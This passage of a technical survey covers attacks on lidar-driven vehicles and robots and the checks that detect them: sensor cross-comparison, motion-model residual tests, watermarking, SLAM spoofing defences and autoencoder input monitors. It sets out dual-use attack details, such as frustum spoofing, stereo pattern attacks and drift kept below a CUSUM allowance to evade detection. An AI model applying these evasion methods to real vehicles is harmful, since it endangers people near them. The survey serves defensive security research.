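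A more recent design, *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), limits the comparison to the area around the car where a mistake would be dangerous. Software calculates this zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Within it, the software compares the class, distance and size of the objects reported by separate camera and lidar networks. The limits on acceptable differences come from a safety analysis of the vehicle. Ignoring distant objects avoids many harmless mismatches, such as those caused by the lidar's longer range.

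Aslam and colleagues tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, where they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network reported no vehicle. When the poster entered the zone, the software triggered an emergency stop. This was a demonstration, and the researchers didn't measure detection or false alarm rates. They also didn't attack the lidar, and the mistake in this test came from the camera network.

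A detector can also compare learned features, the numbers that a network computes from each sensor's data on the way to its output. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed an odd-one-out network that learns to identify the sensor whose features don't match the others, so that a larger network can ignore it. Comparing features could suit a steering network because it doesn't require a list of objects. But a feature mismatch isn't measured in units of length, so a builder can't easily tell whether the threshold corresponds to 2 cm or 2 m. An attacker who knows both networks could also search for a perturbation that changes the steering and still passes the comparison.

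### Why combining sensors is not a check

Many vehicles already use fusion, which combines camera and lidar data into one result. A check keeps the data from each sensor separate and reports when the sensors disagree.

Fusion can still block a crude attack. Hallyburton and colleagues added false cars to KITTI scans without regard to the camera image, and three of the four fusion detectors they tested this way generally accepted fewer than 5% of them. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on clean data. When a fusion detector rejects a false car, the vehicle drives on correctly but gets no warning of the attack.

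How much fusion helps depends on which sensor the network relies on. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine cameras and radar to detect objects or estimate depth. They simulated eight kinds of interference with the camera and three with the radar, using the nuScenes road recordings. Even moderate interference with the camera severely degraded the results despite the radar data, while interference with the radar had a smaller effect. The researchers attributed this partly to the networks' heavy dependence on camera data.

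The network in Fang and Choromanska's truck relies more on lidar than on the cameras, so manipulated lidar input could change the steering. A separate check could compare the lidar with the cameras before the network selects a sensor, and make it use a camera if they disagree. The truck would then steer less accurately, but it would not be using false lidar distances.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

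An attacker who knows about the check will try to avoid causing a disagreement, which can be easy when there is only one camera. A camera image shows an object's direction but doesn't directly measure its distance, so a car's outline in the image fits a car anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. This pyramid with its tip cut off is called a frustum.

Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack places false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, in front of or behind it. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the false points appear to belong to it. In one simulated example, a car 25 m away had 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 false points about 7 m behind it, and a fusion detector placed the car there instead.

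They tested the spoofing physically on a VLP-16 lidar. A laser behind a parked car, aimed over its roof at the lidar, created clusters of false points at different distances. They repeated the test with the car moving, but the laser and lidar stayed still in both tests. Hitting a moving vehicle's lidar would require accurate aiming, which they didn't demonstrate.

The success rates come from simulations on KITTI. For nearly every car 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination of distance and up to 200 points made the detector report a false car, and this held for all seven detectors in the main test. This result overstates what a real attacker could expect, because the attacker would have to choose a good combination in advance. Still, the choice didn't have to be very precise, since random clusters worked about as well as points copied from real cars.

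The attack can also work against software that tracks objects over time. In another simulation, the researchers added ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted that a car would hit the victim vehicle about a second later. Baidu's Apollo software also braked sharply when the researchers ran it on altered recordings from a driving simulator.

The occlusion checks didn't help much. More than 92% of the frustum attacks in a smaller sample passed CARLO with every detector. Between 58% and about 90% passed Shadow-Catcher when the researchers combined it with fusion detectors, even though it also rejected most real objects. The researchers rebuilt Shadow-Catcher because its code wasn't public, and they used real detector output instead of hand-labelled boxes. This probably explains much of the difference from its original results.

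Stereo cameras can close this gap at short range because they measure distance. On the example robot, moving a surface from 2 m to 5 m changes its disparity by about 25 pixels, while moving a car from 25 m to 32 m changes it by only 0.7 pixels, about three times the matching error. Stereo cameras therefore protect a small, slow robot better than a car, because the obstacles that affect the robot's steering are usually close.

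Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) built objects that deceive camera and lidar networks at the same time. Hallyburton and colleagues report that Cao's team used a computer to adjust an object's shape and surface, which requires detailed knowledge of the networks or of very similar ones. Khan and Hasan describe work in this area that used 3D-printed objects, so the attack is not limited to simulation. Comparing depths can't detect the attack, because the object is really there and both sensors measure its distance correctly. The networks then fail to recognise it. A steering network that responds to the raw distances might still avoid the object, but this would need testing.

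Khan and Hasan's own attack, the Cross-Modal Phantom, makes a nonexistent object appear in both camera and lidar data at once. They propose projecting an infrared image for the camera while injecting matching points into the lidar. The two signals must line up in direction and arrive close enough in time for the vehicle to combine them. They simulated the result by adding 200 cars and 200 pedestrians, 20 to 40 m ahead, to KITTI images and scans. The detector accepted 85.5% of these objects.

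They did not build the projector or the laser, so this figure applies only if the difficult part of the attack works. It is also unclear how much the matching images contributed, because the system used the PointPillars detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as lidar-only and which false points alone can fool. The attack is more convincing as a warning that a check that compares the two sensors can miss a false object, since the residual is zero when both report it at the same distance.

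A flat mirror may give lidar and cameras the same false distance without any electronics. In the earlier mirror example, the lidar reported a surface at 7 m. Stereo cameras facing the same mirror would also measure 7 m, from the disparity of the reflected wall. The readings match because light reaches both sensors by the same path. A robot could look for the mirror's frame or use an ultrasonic sensor, since sound bounces off the glass, but if the mirror is angled, the echo may miss the sensor.

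### When the cameras are wrong

Attackers can also deceive the cameras that the robot uses to check the lidar. Stereo matching works badly on repeating patterns, because many patches look alike. Suppose the wall 5 m from the example robot has stripes that repeat every 3.6 cm, or 5 pixels in the image. The correct disparity is 16.8 pixels, but 11.8 and 21.8 match just as well. If the software picks one of those, it puts the wall at 7.1 m or 3.9 m.

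Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the depth that stereo cameras report. They link the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A striped fence can cause the same kind of error without an attacker.

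The attack also worked on neural networks that estimate depth, including PSMNet, the network in Zhang and colleagues' check. An attacker could therefore use a projector to trigger that check while the lidar is working correctly. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. They propose using the similarity scores from matching to detect and suppress false depths, since a repeating pattern produces several good matches. A robot could leave areas with several good matches out of the comparison, but an attacker could then use stripes to hide a false lidar reading from the check.

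When two sensors disagree, the residual doesn't show which one is wrong. A lidar reading of 2 m and a stereo reading of 5 m could result from a false box in the lidar scan or from a real box with a pattern that misleads the stereo camera. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a Byzantine fault, in which some components of a computing system give wrong answers and the rest have to work out which answers to rely on.

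Stopping is often reasonable in either case, but if the robot stops at every disagreement, anyone with a striped board can halt it. If it always trusts the cameras, an attacker can make it ignore a correct lidar reading and drive into something. Butcher (2022), in *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems*, quotes Hallyburton as saying that stereo cameras are a promising check. Hallyburton added that nobody had sufficiently validated software for judging whether the cameras agree with the lidar, or for deciding what to do if they don't.

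### Adding a third sensor

With a third measurement, the robot can check which sensor disagrees with the other two. If the lidar measures 2.0 m, the stereo cameras 5.0 m and a radar 5.2 m, the lidar is probably wrong. The robot can use the middle value, 5.0 m, which is close to the true distance if at most one sensor is badly off.

Zhang and colleagues developed a version with one lidar and three cameras, one of which serves as the reference. Each of the other three sensors, together with the reference camera, produces a depth map, and the software compares the three maps in pairs. If at most one sensor is under attack, the pattern of disagreements identifies it.

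| Sensor under attack | Lidar and camera 1 | Lidar and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| Lidar | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Camera 1 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Camera 2 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Reference camera | disagree | disagree | disagree |

In simulated attacks on KITTI, this method identified the attacked sensor 98% of the time on average, and 99% of the time when that sensor was the lidar. With n cameras, it can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors.

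The method depends on its assumption about the number of attacks. If an attacker spoofs cameras 1 and 2, all three comparisons disagree. The method then flags the reference camera, which is working correctly, and keeps using the two that aren't. One projected pattern could spoof several cameras at once, so the three cameras are not independent checks on one another. The Connected Dependability Cage also calls for a majority vote among several perception networks, but the test car ran only two, so the voting remains untested.

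A radar is more independent because it uses radio waves. Zhou and colleagues note that it measures range and speed precisely and works in darkness, glare, rain and fog. But its readings are sparse, so it can confirm that something is about 2 m ahead but not each of the lidar's beams. It would help detect a false box, but not a 2 cm shift. Zhou and colleagues did not study attacks on lidar, so their results don't show how well a radar would detect them.

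Comparing lidar with camera depths can take little computation on a small robot, because the robot needs those depths only at the 255 pixels where lidar points fall. Matching patches of 11 by 11 pixels at 64 possible disparities takes about 2 million basic operations per scan, a small fraction of the 36 million that one steering decision takes on Fang and Choromanska's truck. This estimate assumes a simple matching method, one of the methods that Bhupathiraju and colleagues deceived. A more robust method would probably need more computation.

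Hardware and calibration are likely to be the larger expense. Hallyburton notes that protecting a whole car would take several stereo pairs. The example robot would need four pairs, or eight cameras, and enough radars to cover the TiM571's 270 degrees. Its builder could save money by giving the steering network only the 85 degrees that one pair can check, but the robot would then steer without readings from the walls directly beside it.

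## Comparing lidar with the vehicle's own motion

Most UGVs already carry wheel encoders, which measure how far each wheel has turned, and an IMU, which measures acceleration and rotation. Together they are a cheaper reference than cameras for checking the lidar. The robot's computer can use their readings to calculate how the distances to fixed surroundings should change between scans in every direction the lidar covers. Lasers and mirrors that deceive the lidar don't affect either type of sensor.

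The comparison only tests changes in measured distance. Encoders measure how far the robot has moved, for example 10 cm, but not how far away the wall is, so a constant error present from the start produces no disagreement.

### Predicting the next scan

Take a robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. If the encoders give wheel speeds v_L and v_R, and the wheels are a distance B apart, the robot's forward speed v and turning rate ω are

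v = (v_L + v_R) / 2, ω = (v_R − v_L) / B

The gyroscope in an IMU measures the turning rate ω directly, and wheel slip doesn't affect the measurement. For a vehicle with steered front wheels, *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) uses the bicycle model to calculate the turning rate from the speed and steering angle. The model treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel.

Let p be the shortest distance to a flat wall, taken from the latest scan. After a time Δt, the model predicts

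p̂ = p − v × Δt × cos γ

where γ is the angle between the direction of travel and the direct line to the wall. The residual r is the measured distance minus p̂. For a robot heading straight for a wall 5 m away at 1 m/s, with 10 scans a second, the prediction is 4.90 m. If the lidar reports 4.80 m, the residual is −10 cm.

A false box that stays 2 m ahead of this robot has a residual of +10 cm on every scan. To avoid that, the attacker must bring the box closer at the robot's speed. A person walking past also causes a residual, so the check works best on walls and other fixed surfaces.

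### Chi-squared and cumulative sum tests

Suppose the software averages 16 beams to measure the wall's distance. If each beam has 20 mm of random scatter, the average has 5 mm, and the difference between two scans has about 7 mm. Call this σ. The chi-squared test compares the squared residual with the noise:

q = r² / σ²

To test several residuals at once, the software puts them in a vector r and computes q = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where the matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how they vary together. It raises an alarm if q exceeds a limit from the chi-squared distribution. For a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit is 7.88 for one residual and 12.84 for three.

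With σ at 7 mm, the test flags any residual larger than about 20 mm. It would therefore detect a sudden 2 cm shift of the whole wall, which breaks no occlusion rule, about half the time. The shift produces a large residual in only one scan, because the next prediction starts from the altered distance. The software therefore can't wait for a second flagged scan before raising an alarm, and at 10 scans a second, a 0.5% false alarm rate means three false alarms a minute.

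The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up residuals that are each too small to trigger an alarm. Quinonez and colleagues use the form

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

and raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b keeps S near zero when there is no attack. With b at 10 mm and τ at 50 mm, a persistent residual of 15 mm adds about 5 mm per scan and triggers the alarm in roughly a second. The chi-squared test would flag only a quarter of those scans. An attacker could cause such a residual by bringing a false wall closer 15 cm/s too fast.

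### A drift of 1 mm per scan

Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s along the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. An attacker with access to the lidar data makes the right wall appear another 1 mm closer, and the left wall another 1 mm farther away, with each scan. The steering network turns slightly left to compensate. After a minute, or 600 scans, the lidar readings are still 1 m on both sides, but the robot is 60 cm left of the middle and 40 cm from the left wall.

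To drift like this, the robot has to head 0.57 degrees left of the corridor's direction. The motion model therefore predicts that the right wall will recede by 1 mm per scan. The lidar data show no change, so the residual is −1 mm and q is 0.02, far below the limit of 7.88.

CUSUM misses the drift too if it adds absolute values. Noise of 7 mm already gives |r| an average of 5.6 mm, and the drift raises that by less than 0.06 mm. Keeping the sign solves this, because the noise then largely cancels while the drift adds up. The software runs one sum for each direction:

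S⁺(k+1) = max(0, S⁺(k) + r(k) − b), S⁻(k+1) = max(0, S⁻(k) − r(k) − b)

With b at 0.5 mm and τ at 50 mm, S⁻ grows by 0.5 mm per scan and triggers the alarm after about 10 seconds. By then the robot is 10 cm off its line.

These settings assume nearly perfect odometry, the estimate of movement from the encoders and IMU. If the robot's wheels are 50 cm apart and one is 0.1% larger than its configured size, the encoders misjudge the heading by 0.11 degrees a second. That error triggers the same alarm after about 10 seconds, with no attacker present. A gyroscope with an error of 0.01 degrees a second still causes a false alarm within a minute.

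Restarting the sums every 20 seconds doesn't prevent that false alarm, because the gyroscope's heading error keeps growing and the residual grows with it. A larger allowance would delay the false alarm but let an attacker add a larger error to each scan without being detected. Even with b at 0.5 mm, an attacker who adds 0.4 mm per scan stays below the allowance and moves the robot 24 cm in a minute. The robot could correct its heading by measuring the angle of the corridor walls with the lidar, but then the reference would depend on the data it is supposed to check.

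Accelerometers are a poor substitute for encoders because the computer has to integrate their readings twice to get a distance. *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (Fukunaga and Sugawara, 2024) cites an error of about 2 m after 30 seconds even for a highly accurate IMU.

### Tests on ground robots

In *RoboADS* (2018), Guo, Kim and colleagues presented an anomaly detector for mobile robots. They had tested an earlier detector, RIDS, on a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera III, in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017). The robot drove at about 5 cm/s around three boxes in an area of 3 by 4 m. It had wheel encoders and a lidar covering 240 degrees, and it received position data from a motion-capture system in the room. The software had a map of the walls, so it could estimate the robot's position and heading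 from any one of the three sensors.

RIDS tests several hypotheses in parallel, each treating one sensor as trusted and the others as suspect. For each hypothesis, it predicts the robot's movement from the planned wheel commands and uses the trusted sensor to estimate how far the wheels departed from those commands. It then compares the suspect sensors with the corrected prediction. It picks the hypothesis that fits best, applies a chi-squared test at the 0.5% level, and raises an alarm if the test flags two steps in a row. Unlike a majority vote, RIDS can identify the correct sensor even when the other two are false and agree with each other, because the false pair doesn't match the robot's commands.

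In 11 attack scenarios and nine clean runs, RIDS raised false alarms on 0.86% of time steps and missed attacks on 0.97%. It detected sensor attacks after an average of 0.35 seconds, during which the robot moved less than 2 cm. The table lists the delays for attacks on a single sensor.

| Attack | Detection delay |
|---|---|
| Motion-capture position shifted by 7 cm | 0.30 s |
| Motion-capture position shifted by 10 cm | 0.24 s |
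| Left wheel encoder advanced by 100 steps | 0.43 s |
| Lidar cable cut, so every distance read 0 m | 0.23 s |
| Lidar partly blocked, so the distance to the left wall was wrong | 0.55 s |

Both lidar attacks were crude, and neither could have turned the robot, which steered by the motion-capture data. Shifts of less than 2 cm in that data went undetected. The smallest detectable shift in the lidar data is probably larger, because wheel-speed estimates based on the lidar had about three times the spread of those based on either of the other sensors. A robot outdoors would also lack the motion-capture system, one of the two more precise references in this test.

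Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a drone and a small car built on a rally-car chassis. The car used a camera to follow a line on the floor. The researchers fitted the motion model to recorded drives and predicted each reading with an extended Kalman filter, which combines predictions and measurements according to their uncertainty. When they shifted the reported position of the line by 50 cm, CUSUM raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The monitor used only about 2% of processor time. The car also carried a lidar for avoiding collisions, but the monitor didn't check it.

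SAVIOR's developers compared it with a method that Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, had applied to eleven vehicles, including a ground rover. That method uses a simpler, linear motion model and adds up errors over a fixed time window before resetting to zero. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, while the older method needed a rate of around 40% to detect as many. SAVIOR also did better on the car. However, an attacker who knows SAVIOR's settings can shift a reading once by τ + b and then hold the residual at b indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

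*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) tests DeLorean, a system that identifies which sensors are under attack. On an Aion R1 ground rover, it identified them correctly every time when one or two sensors were attacked, and 80% of the time when three were. False alarm rates were between 2% and 6% across the rover and three drones. The paper groups its results by the number of sensors attacked and gives no separate figure for lidar.

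### Allowing for brief faults

A wheel that slips on wet leaves makes the odometry disagree with the lidar for a moment. Park, Ivanov and colleagues addressed such transient faults in 2015, using data from the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle. In their approach, as described in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), several sensors measure the same quantity, and each reports a range of possible values instead of a single number. A separate model for each sensor describes the faults to expect.

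The encoders might put the robot's speed between 0.97 and 1.03 m/s, while successive lidar scans put it between 1.10 and 1.20 m/s. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one sensor is wrong. If the fault model allows two such conflicts in any ten scans, the software raises an alarm at the third. This makes a slipping wheel less likely to cause a false alarm, but an attacker can alter two scans in every ten without triggering one. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* criticises the approach for not considering an attacker who imitates a transient fault.

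The method needs ranges wide enough to cover normal errors, so it is suited to detecting sudden, large changes. The 1 mm drift changes the apparent sideways speed by only 1 cm/s. If the lidar and encoder ranges are each 6 cm/s wide, they will still overlap.

### Adding a known signal to the controls

In dynamic watermarking, the robot's computer adds a small random signal to its commands and looks for the effect in the sensor readings. For example, if it randomly raises or lowers the speed by 2 cm/s before each scan, at 10 scans a second, the distance to a wall straight ahead should shrink by 2 mm more or 2 mm less between scans than it otherwise would.

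Let e(k) be +1 when the computer raises the speed and −1 when it lowers it, and let a(k) be how much closer the wall came than the ordinary command predicts. Over N scans, the computer calculates

C = (1/N) × (e(1) × a(1) + … + e(N) × a(N))

For genuine readings, C should be close to 2 mm. With 7 mm of noise, its uncertainty is roughly 7/√N mm after N scans, or 0.7 mm after 100. If an attacker replays an old recording, the wall's movements are uncorrelated with the new random signal, so C is close to zero. The computer can therefore detect a replay in about 10 seconds, even if the recording shows the right corridor at the right average speed.

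The test is much weaker against an attacker who alters genuine readings. In the corridor example, the attacker adds a drift to real distances, which still contain the robot's response to the random signal. A mirror also passes the test, because a reflected wall gets closer by the same 2 mm as a real one. A stronger signal would shorten the test, but the robot would lurch visibly, and its motors must be able to follow each change before the next scan.

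### Attacks on lidar localization

Many robots estimate their position by scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates each new scan until it best fits the previous one or a map. A system that also builds the map as it goes performs simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). False points can distort the match and move the estimated position.

Fukunaga and Sugawara simulated a car that used only lidar for SLAM. One second of random false points started an error that kept growing after the laser stopped. After 125 m, the estimated position was 5 m too far to the right. They based the number of false points on laser tests with a VLP-16, including one on a slow-moving Jackal UGV. The shift is equivalent to 4 cm of false sideways movement per metre, or a heading error of about 2.3 degrees. A good gyroscope could detect an error of that size, but the simulated car didn't use one.

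An attacker with access to the data may need to change only a small share of the points. In *SLACK*, Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add false points to scans. Changing 0.8% of the points severely degraded the estimated path in a driving simulator.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a laser to inject a false wall or corner, up to 80 degrees wide, into the lidar scans. The false surface moves from 1 m to 50 m away over five seconds, then starts again. At 10 scans a second, it moves almost 1 m per scan, which is just within the maximum distance at which one of the tested programs matches two points. The program therefore matches the false surface to its earlier position and calculates that the vehicle has moved.

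In simulations on recorded drives with three SLAM programs, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 23% for a false wall that stayed put. A simulated attack counted as successful if the position error reached 3 m. Indoor attacks on a real VLP-16 and IMU on a small mobile rig had success rates close to 100%. Those rates come from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate laser attacks.

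Two of the three programs already combined lidar with IMU data, and the attack still worked. The researchers' defence, ISD-SLAM, instead keeps the two apart. It compares the direction and speed of travel from SLAM with those from inertial dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up measured movements from a known starting point. It calculates

D = w₁ × E_orientation + w₂ × E_speed

where the two E terms are the disagreements in direction and speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from training on a different course. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the SLAM position and continues on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, SLAM restarts and the software joins the new path to the old one.

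ISD-SLAM achieved a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of its alarms were genuine, and a recall, or detection rate, of 0.97 on each of two validation sequences. The researchers tested the detector and the switch to dead reckoning only in simulation. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If half the test readings were under attack, these figures imply that about 4% of attack-free readings triggered false alarms, but if only a tenth were, the rate is below 0.5%. The researchers don't give a detection delay and acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

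The vehicle can rely on dead reckoning only for a limited time, for the same reasons that the corridor drift is hard to detect. To join the paths after an attack, ISD-SLAM also assumes that the vehicle kept a constant velocity during the attack. This assumption is reasonable for a car on a straight road but risky for a small robot that stops and turns.

A robot whose steering network reads raw distances doesn't need to estimate its position to steer. It could run scan matching solely to compare the lidar with its own motion, but this would detect only attacks that disturb the match. A false box on 30 of a TiM571's 810 beams might turn the wheels while the other 780 beams still fit the previous scan.

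### When the motion estimate is the target

The comparison assumes that the motion data are correct, but an attacker can falsify them instead of the lidar input. Software often uses the same data to correct each scan for the vehicle's movement, so false data can also misplace the lidar points. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, calculated how false motion estimates could mislead car-detection software without changing the lidar's measurements.

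In one experiment, researchers divided each scan from the nuScenes road recordings into 100 parts and changed the vehicle's estimated position for each part by up to 10 cm. This reduced the PointRCNN detector's average precision on the easiest cars from 47 to 12. Random position errors of similar size reduced it to 17, so most of the drop didn't require knowledge of the network. Errors that followed a smooth curve were almost as effective as irregular ones, reducing it to 13. Changing the estimated rotation as well reduced it to nearly zero.

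The researchers assumed that an attacker could produce these errors by spoofing satellite navigation, but didn't test this. They also treated each scan as lasting half a second because the recordings were labeled only twice a second, although the lidar turned 20 times a second. A 10 cm error that builds up over half a second corresponds to a speed error of 0.2 m/s. Over a twentieth of a second, it corresponds to 2 m/s, which could easily be detected with wheel encoders.

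A simple way to limit this attack on a slow robot is to correct the points using encoders and a gyroscope, without satellite navigation. At 1 m/s and 10 scans a second, the robot moves only 10 cm during a scan, so a 1% error in the measured distance misplaces a point by at most 1 mm.

To evade this comparison, the attacker would have to falsify the encoders or gyroscope too. Quinonez and colleagues cite attacks that use sound to disturb gyroscopes, and on a robot running the original ROS, a program that can publish false scans can usually publish false wheel speeds as well. Someone who controls both can make them agree, so the residual in the corridor example stays at zero while the robot drifts towards the wall. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the software for each sensor runs in isolation and that the attacker can't compromise all of it at once. A builder could get closer to that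 isolation by wiring the encoders directly to the processor that runs the check, instead of sending their data over the same network as the lidar scans.

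## Monitoring the steering network

If an attacker falsifies both the lidar scans and the wheel speeds, comparing the two won't expose the attack. The robot's software can still check the steering network's input and output. An input monitor measures how closely a scan resembles the network's training data, and a command monitor tests whether the steering command suits the surroundings. Nearly all published tests of these monitors use camera images, so the case for using them with lidar rests mostly on extrapolating from those results.

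### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Suppose a robot's builder trains one on clean TiM571 scans and makes it squeeze 810 distances into 30 numbers. Thirty numbers can't describe every possible scan, so the network comes to describe the common ones, with their straight walls, corners and doorways. It rebuilds an ordinary corridor well and a strange scan badly. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error

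E = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

where x is a measured distance and x̂ the rebuilt one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the input to a range of possible codes instead of a single one, so the software can draw several slightly different reconstructions of the same scan.

Deep support vector data description (SVDD) uses a network that maps every training input close to one central point. It scores a new input by its distance from that point, without rebuilding the input.

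### Turning a score into an alarm

A reconstruction error of 20,000 means nothing until someone knows what clean scans score. Conformal anomaly detection supplies the comparison. The builder sets aside a calibration set, clean inputs that play no part in training, and computes the score of each. For a new input, the software then calculates

p = calibration inputs that score at least as high / all calibration inputs

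If 12 of 1,000 calibration scans score at least as high as a new scan, p is 0.012. As long as the robot drives in the same conditions as during calibration, p will fall below 0.01 on about 1% of clean scans, regardless of how the scores are distributed, so the builder can set the false alarm rate in advance. The method doesn't guarantee a detection rate, and the false alarm rate no longer holds once the robot enters an unfamiliar building.

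At 15 scans a second, 1% still means nine false alarms a minute. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce them by combining several p-values. Their VAE monitor draws N reconstructions of each input, computes a p-value for each, and calculates

M = ∫₀¹ (a × p₁^(a−1)) × … × (a × p_N^(a−1)) da

M becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. Because the range is so wide, the software takes the logarithm and adds it up over time, as in the cumulative sum test for motion residuals:

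S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + log M(t) − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. One tested setting uses N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. In this setting, if every p-value is 0.01, S grows by about 13 per image and the detector raises the alarm after 12 images.

The formula treats the p-values as independent, which is doubtful. All ten reconstructions are compared with the same input, so their errors tend to be high or low together, and M overstates the evidence. In one clean run, a speed limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly raised M for a while. The SVDD monitor has only one score per input, so it combines the p-values from the last N inputs instead. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that those p-values aren't guaranteed to be independent either.

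### Tests in simulated driving

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on a car in the CARLA simulator. One test used an emergency braking system whose network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The training images contained no more than light rain. In heavier rain the estimates were off, by almost 11 m in one run, and the car hit the obstacle.

With suitable settings, both monitors detected the heavier rain in all 92 runs that contained it and raised no false alarms in 108 clean runs. With N = 10, the average detection delay was about 0.9 seconds. The clean runs may be too short to show that false alarms are rare. If they lasted about seven seconds each, like the one the researchers describe in detail, they add up to about 13 minutes of driving, and a monitor that averages ten false alarms an hour could raise none in that time. The researchers also searched for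 thresholds that gave a short delay, and they don't mention testing them on a separate set of runs.

The other test is closer to a UGV with a steering network. CARLA includes an end-to-end network that steers, accelerates and brakes from camera images, and an earlier team had found that black lines painted on the road could make it leave its path. In 105 attacked runs around a right-hand corner, the car crashed 69 times. The monitors detected the attack in all 105 runs, including the 36 without a crash, because they measure how unusual the image is, not how dangerous the command is. The researchers report no clean runs for this test, so the monitors' false alarm rate in it is unknown. They had trained and calibrated the monitors on only 633 images, in two kinds of weather.

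### Why an altered scan can look familiar

A 2 cm change to a lidar scan is much harder for an autoencoder to detect than heavy rain or black lines, which visibly change an image. Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that VAEs have difficulty reproducing fine detail, so even clean inputs have some reconstruction error, and a small perturbation is detectable only if it raises the error noticeably above that level.

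Suppose the autoencoder for the TiM571 typically reconstructs each distance with an error of 5 cm. The total squared error for a clean scan is then 810 × 25, or 20,250 cm². A jagged perturbation of 2 cm on every beam adds about 810 × 4, or 3,240 cm², which is 16%. The error probably varies by more than that between a bare corridor and a cluttered office, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in the office will also miss the perturbation. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) likewise notes that detectors based on reconstruction error have often struggled with lidar point clouds.

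A uniform shift is even harder to catch. If every reading in a corridor scan gets slightly shorter, the result looks much like a scan from a slightly narrower corridor, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changes.

The underlying problem is that the reconstruction error depends on how far the scan is from ordinary scans, while the change in steering depends on how well the perturbation lines up with the steering network's weights. A monitor trained only on clean scans has no information about those weights.

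Koutsoukos suggests multiplying the reconstruction error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the network's output. This would help if a few beams largely determine the steering, because the monitor could then ignore poorly reconstructed clutter elsewhere. It wouldn't help in the linear example with 1,000 equally weighted beams.

### Including the network's output

A monitor can also use the network's output. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) built the braking system's distance estimate into the VAE, so that the codes from which the VAE rebuilds an image depend on the distance the network has just estimated.

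The researchers then used the network's gradients to alter each camera image slightly, so that the estimated distance moved towards 100 m even when the stopped car was close. In the run they describe, the distance error reached almost 20 m and the car crashed. Because the VAE had the wrong distance, it reconstructed an image with the stopped car far away. This differed greatly from the real image, so the reconstruction error was large. The monitor detected the attack in all 100 attacked runs and raised no false alarms in 100 clean ones. The average detection delay was between one and nine images, or at most 0.45 seconds, depending on the settings.

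The same design might suit a lidar steering network. If a 2 cm perturbation makes the network steer 11 degrees left in a straight corridor, the VAE would rebuild a scan in which that turn makes sense, perhaps a corridor that bends left, with walls tens of centimetres away from the measured ones. The larger the effect on the steering, the easier the attack would be to detect.

Nobody has published such a test with lidar. The attack on the braking system also took only a single step along the gradient and did not try to deceive the monitor, and the researchers leave attacks that do so to future work. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) adds a measure of each input's relevance to the output, similar to the weighting that Koutsoukos suggests, and again demonstrates it on simulated emergency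 braking.

### A network that can reject its input

Running a VAE next to the steering network costs computing time that a small robot may not have. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, put both tasks into one network. They divide the steering range into classes, and the network learns a prototype for each class, a typical set of features. For an input with features f, the distance to the prototype w of class k is

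φ_k = |f − w_k|²

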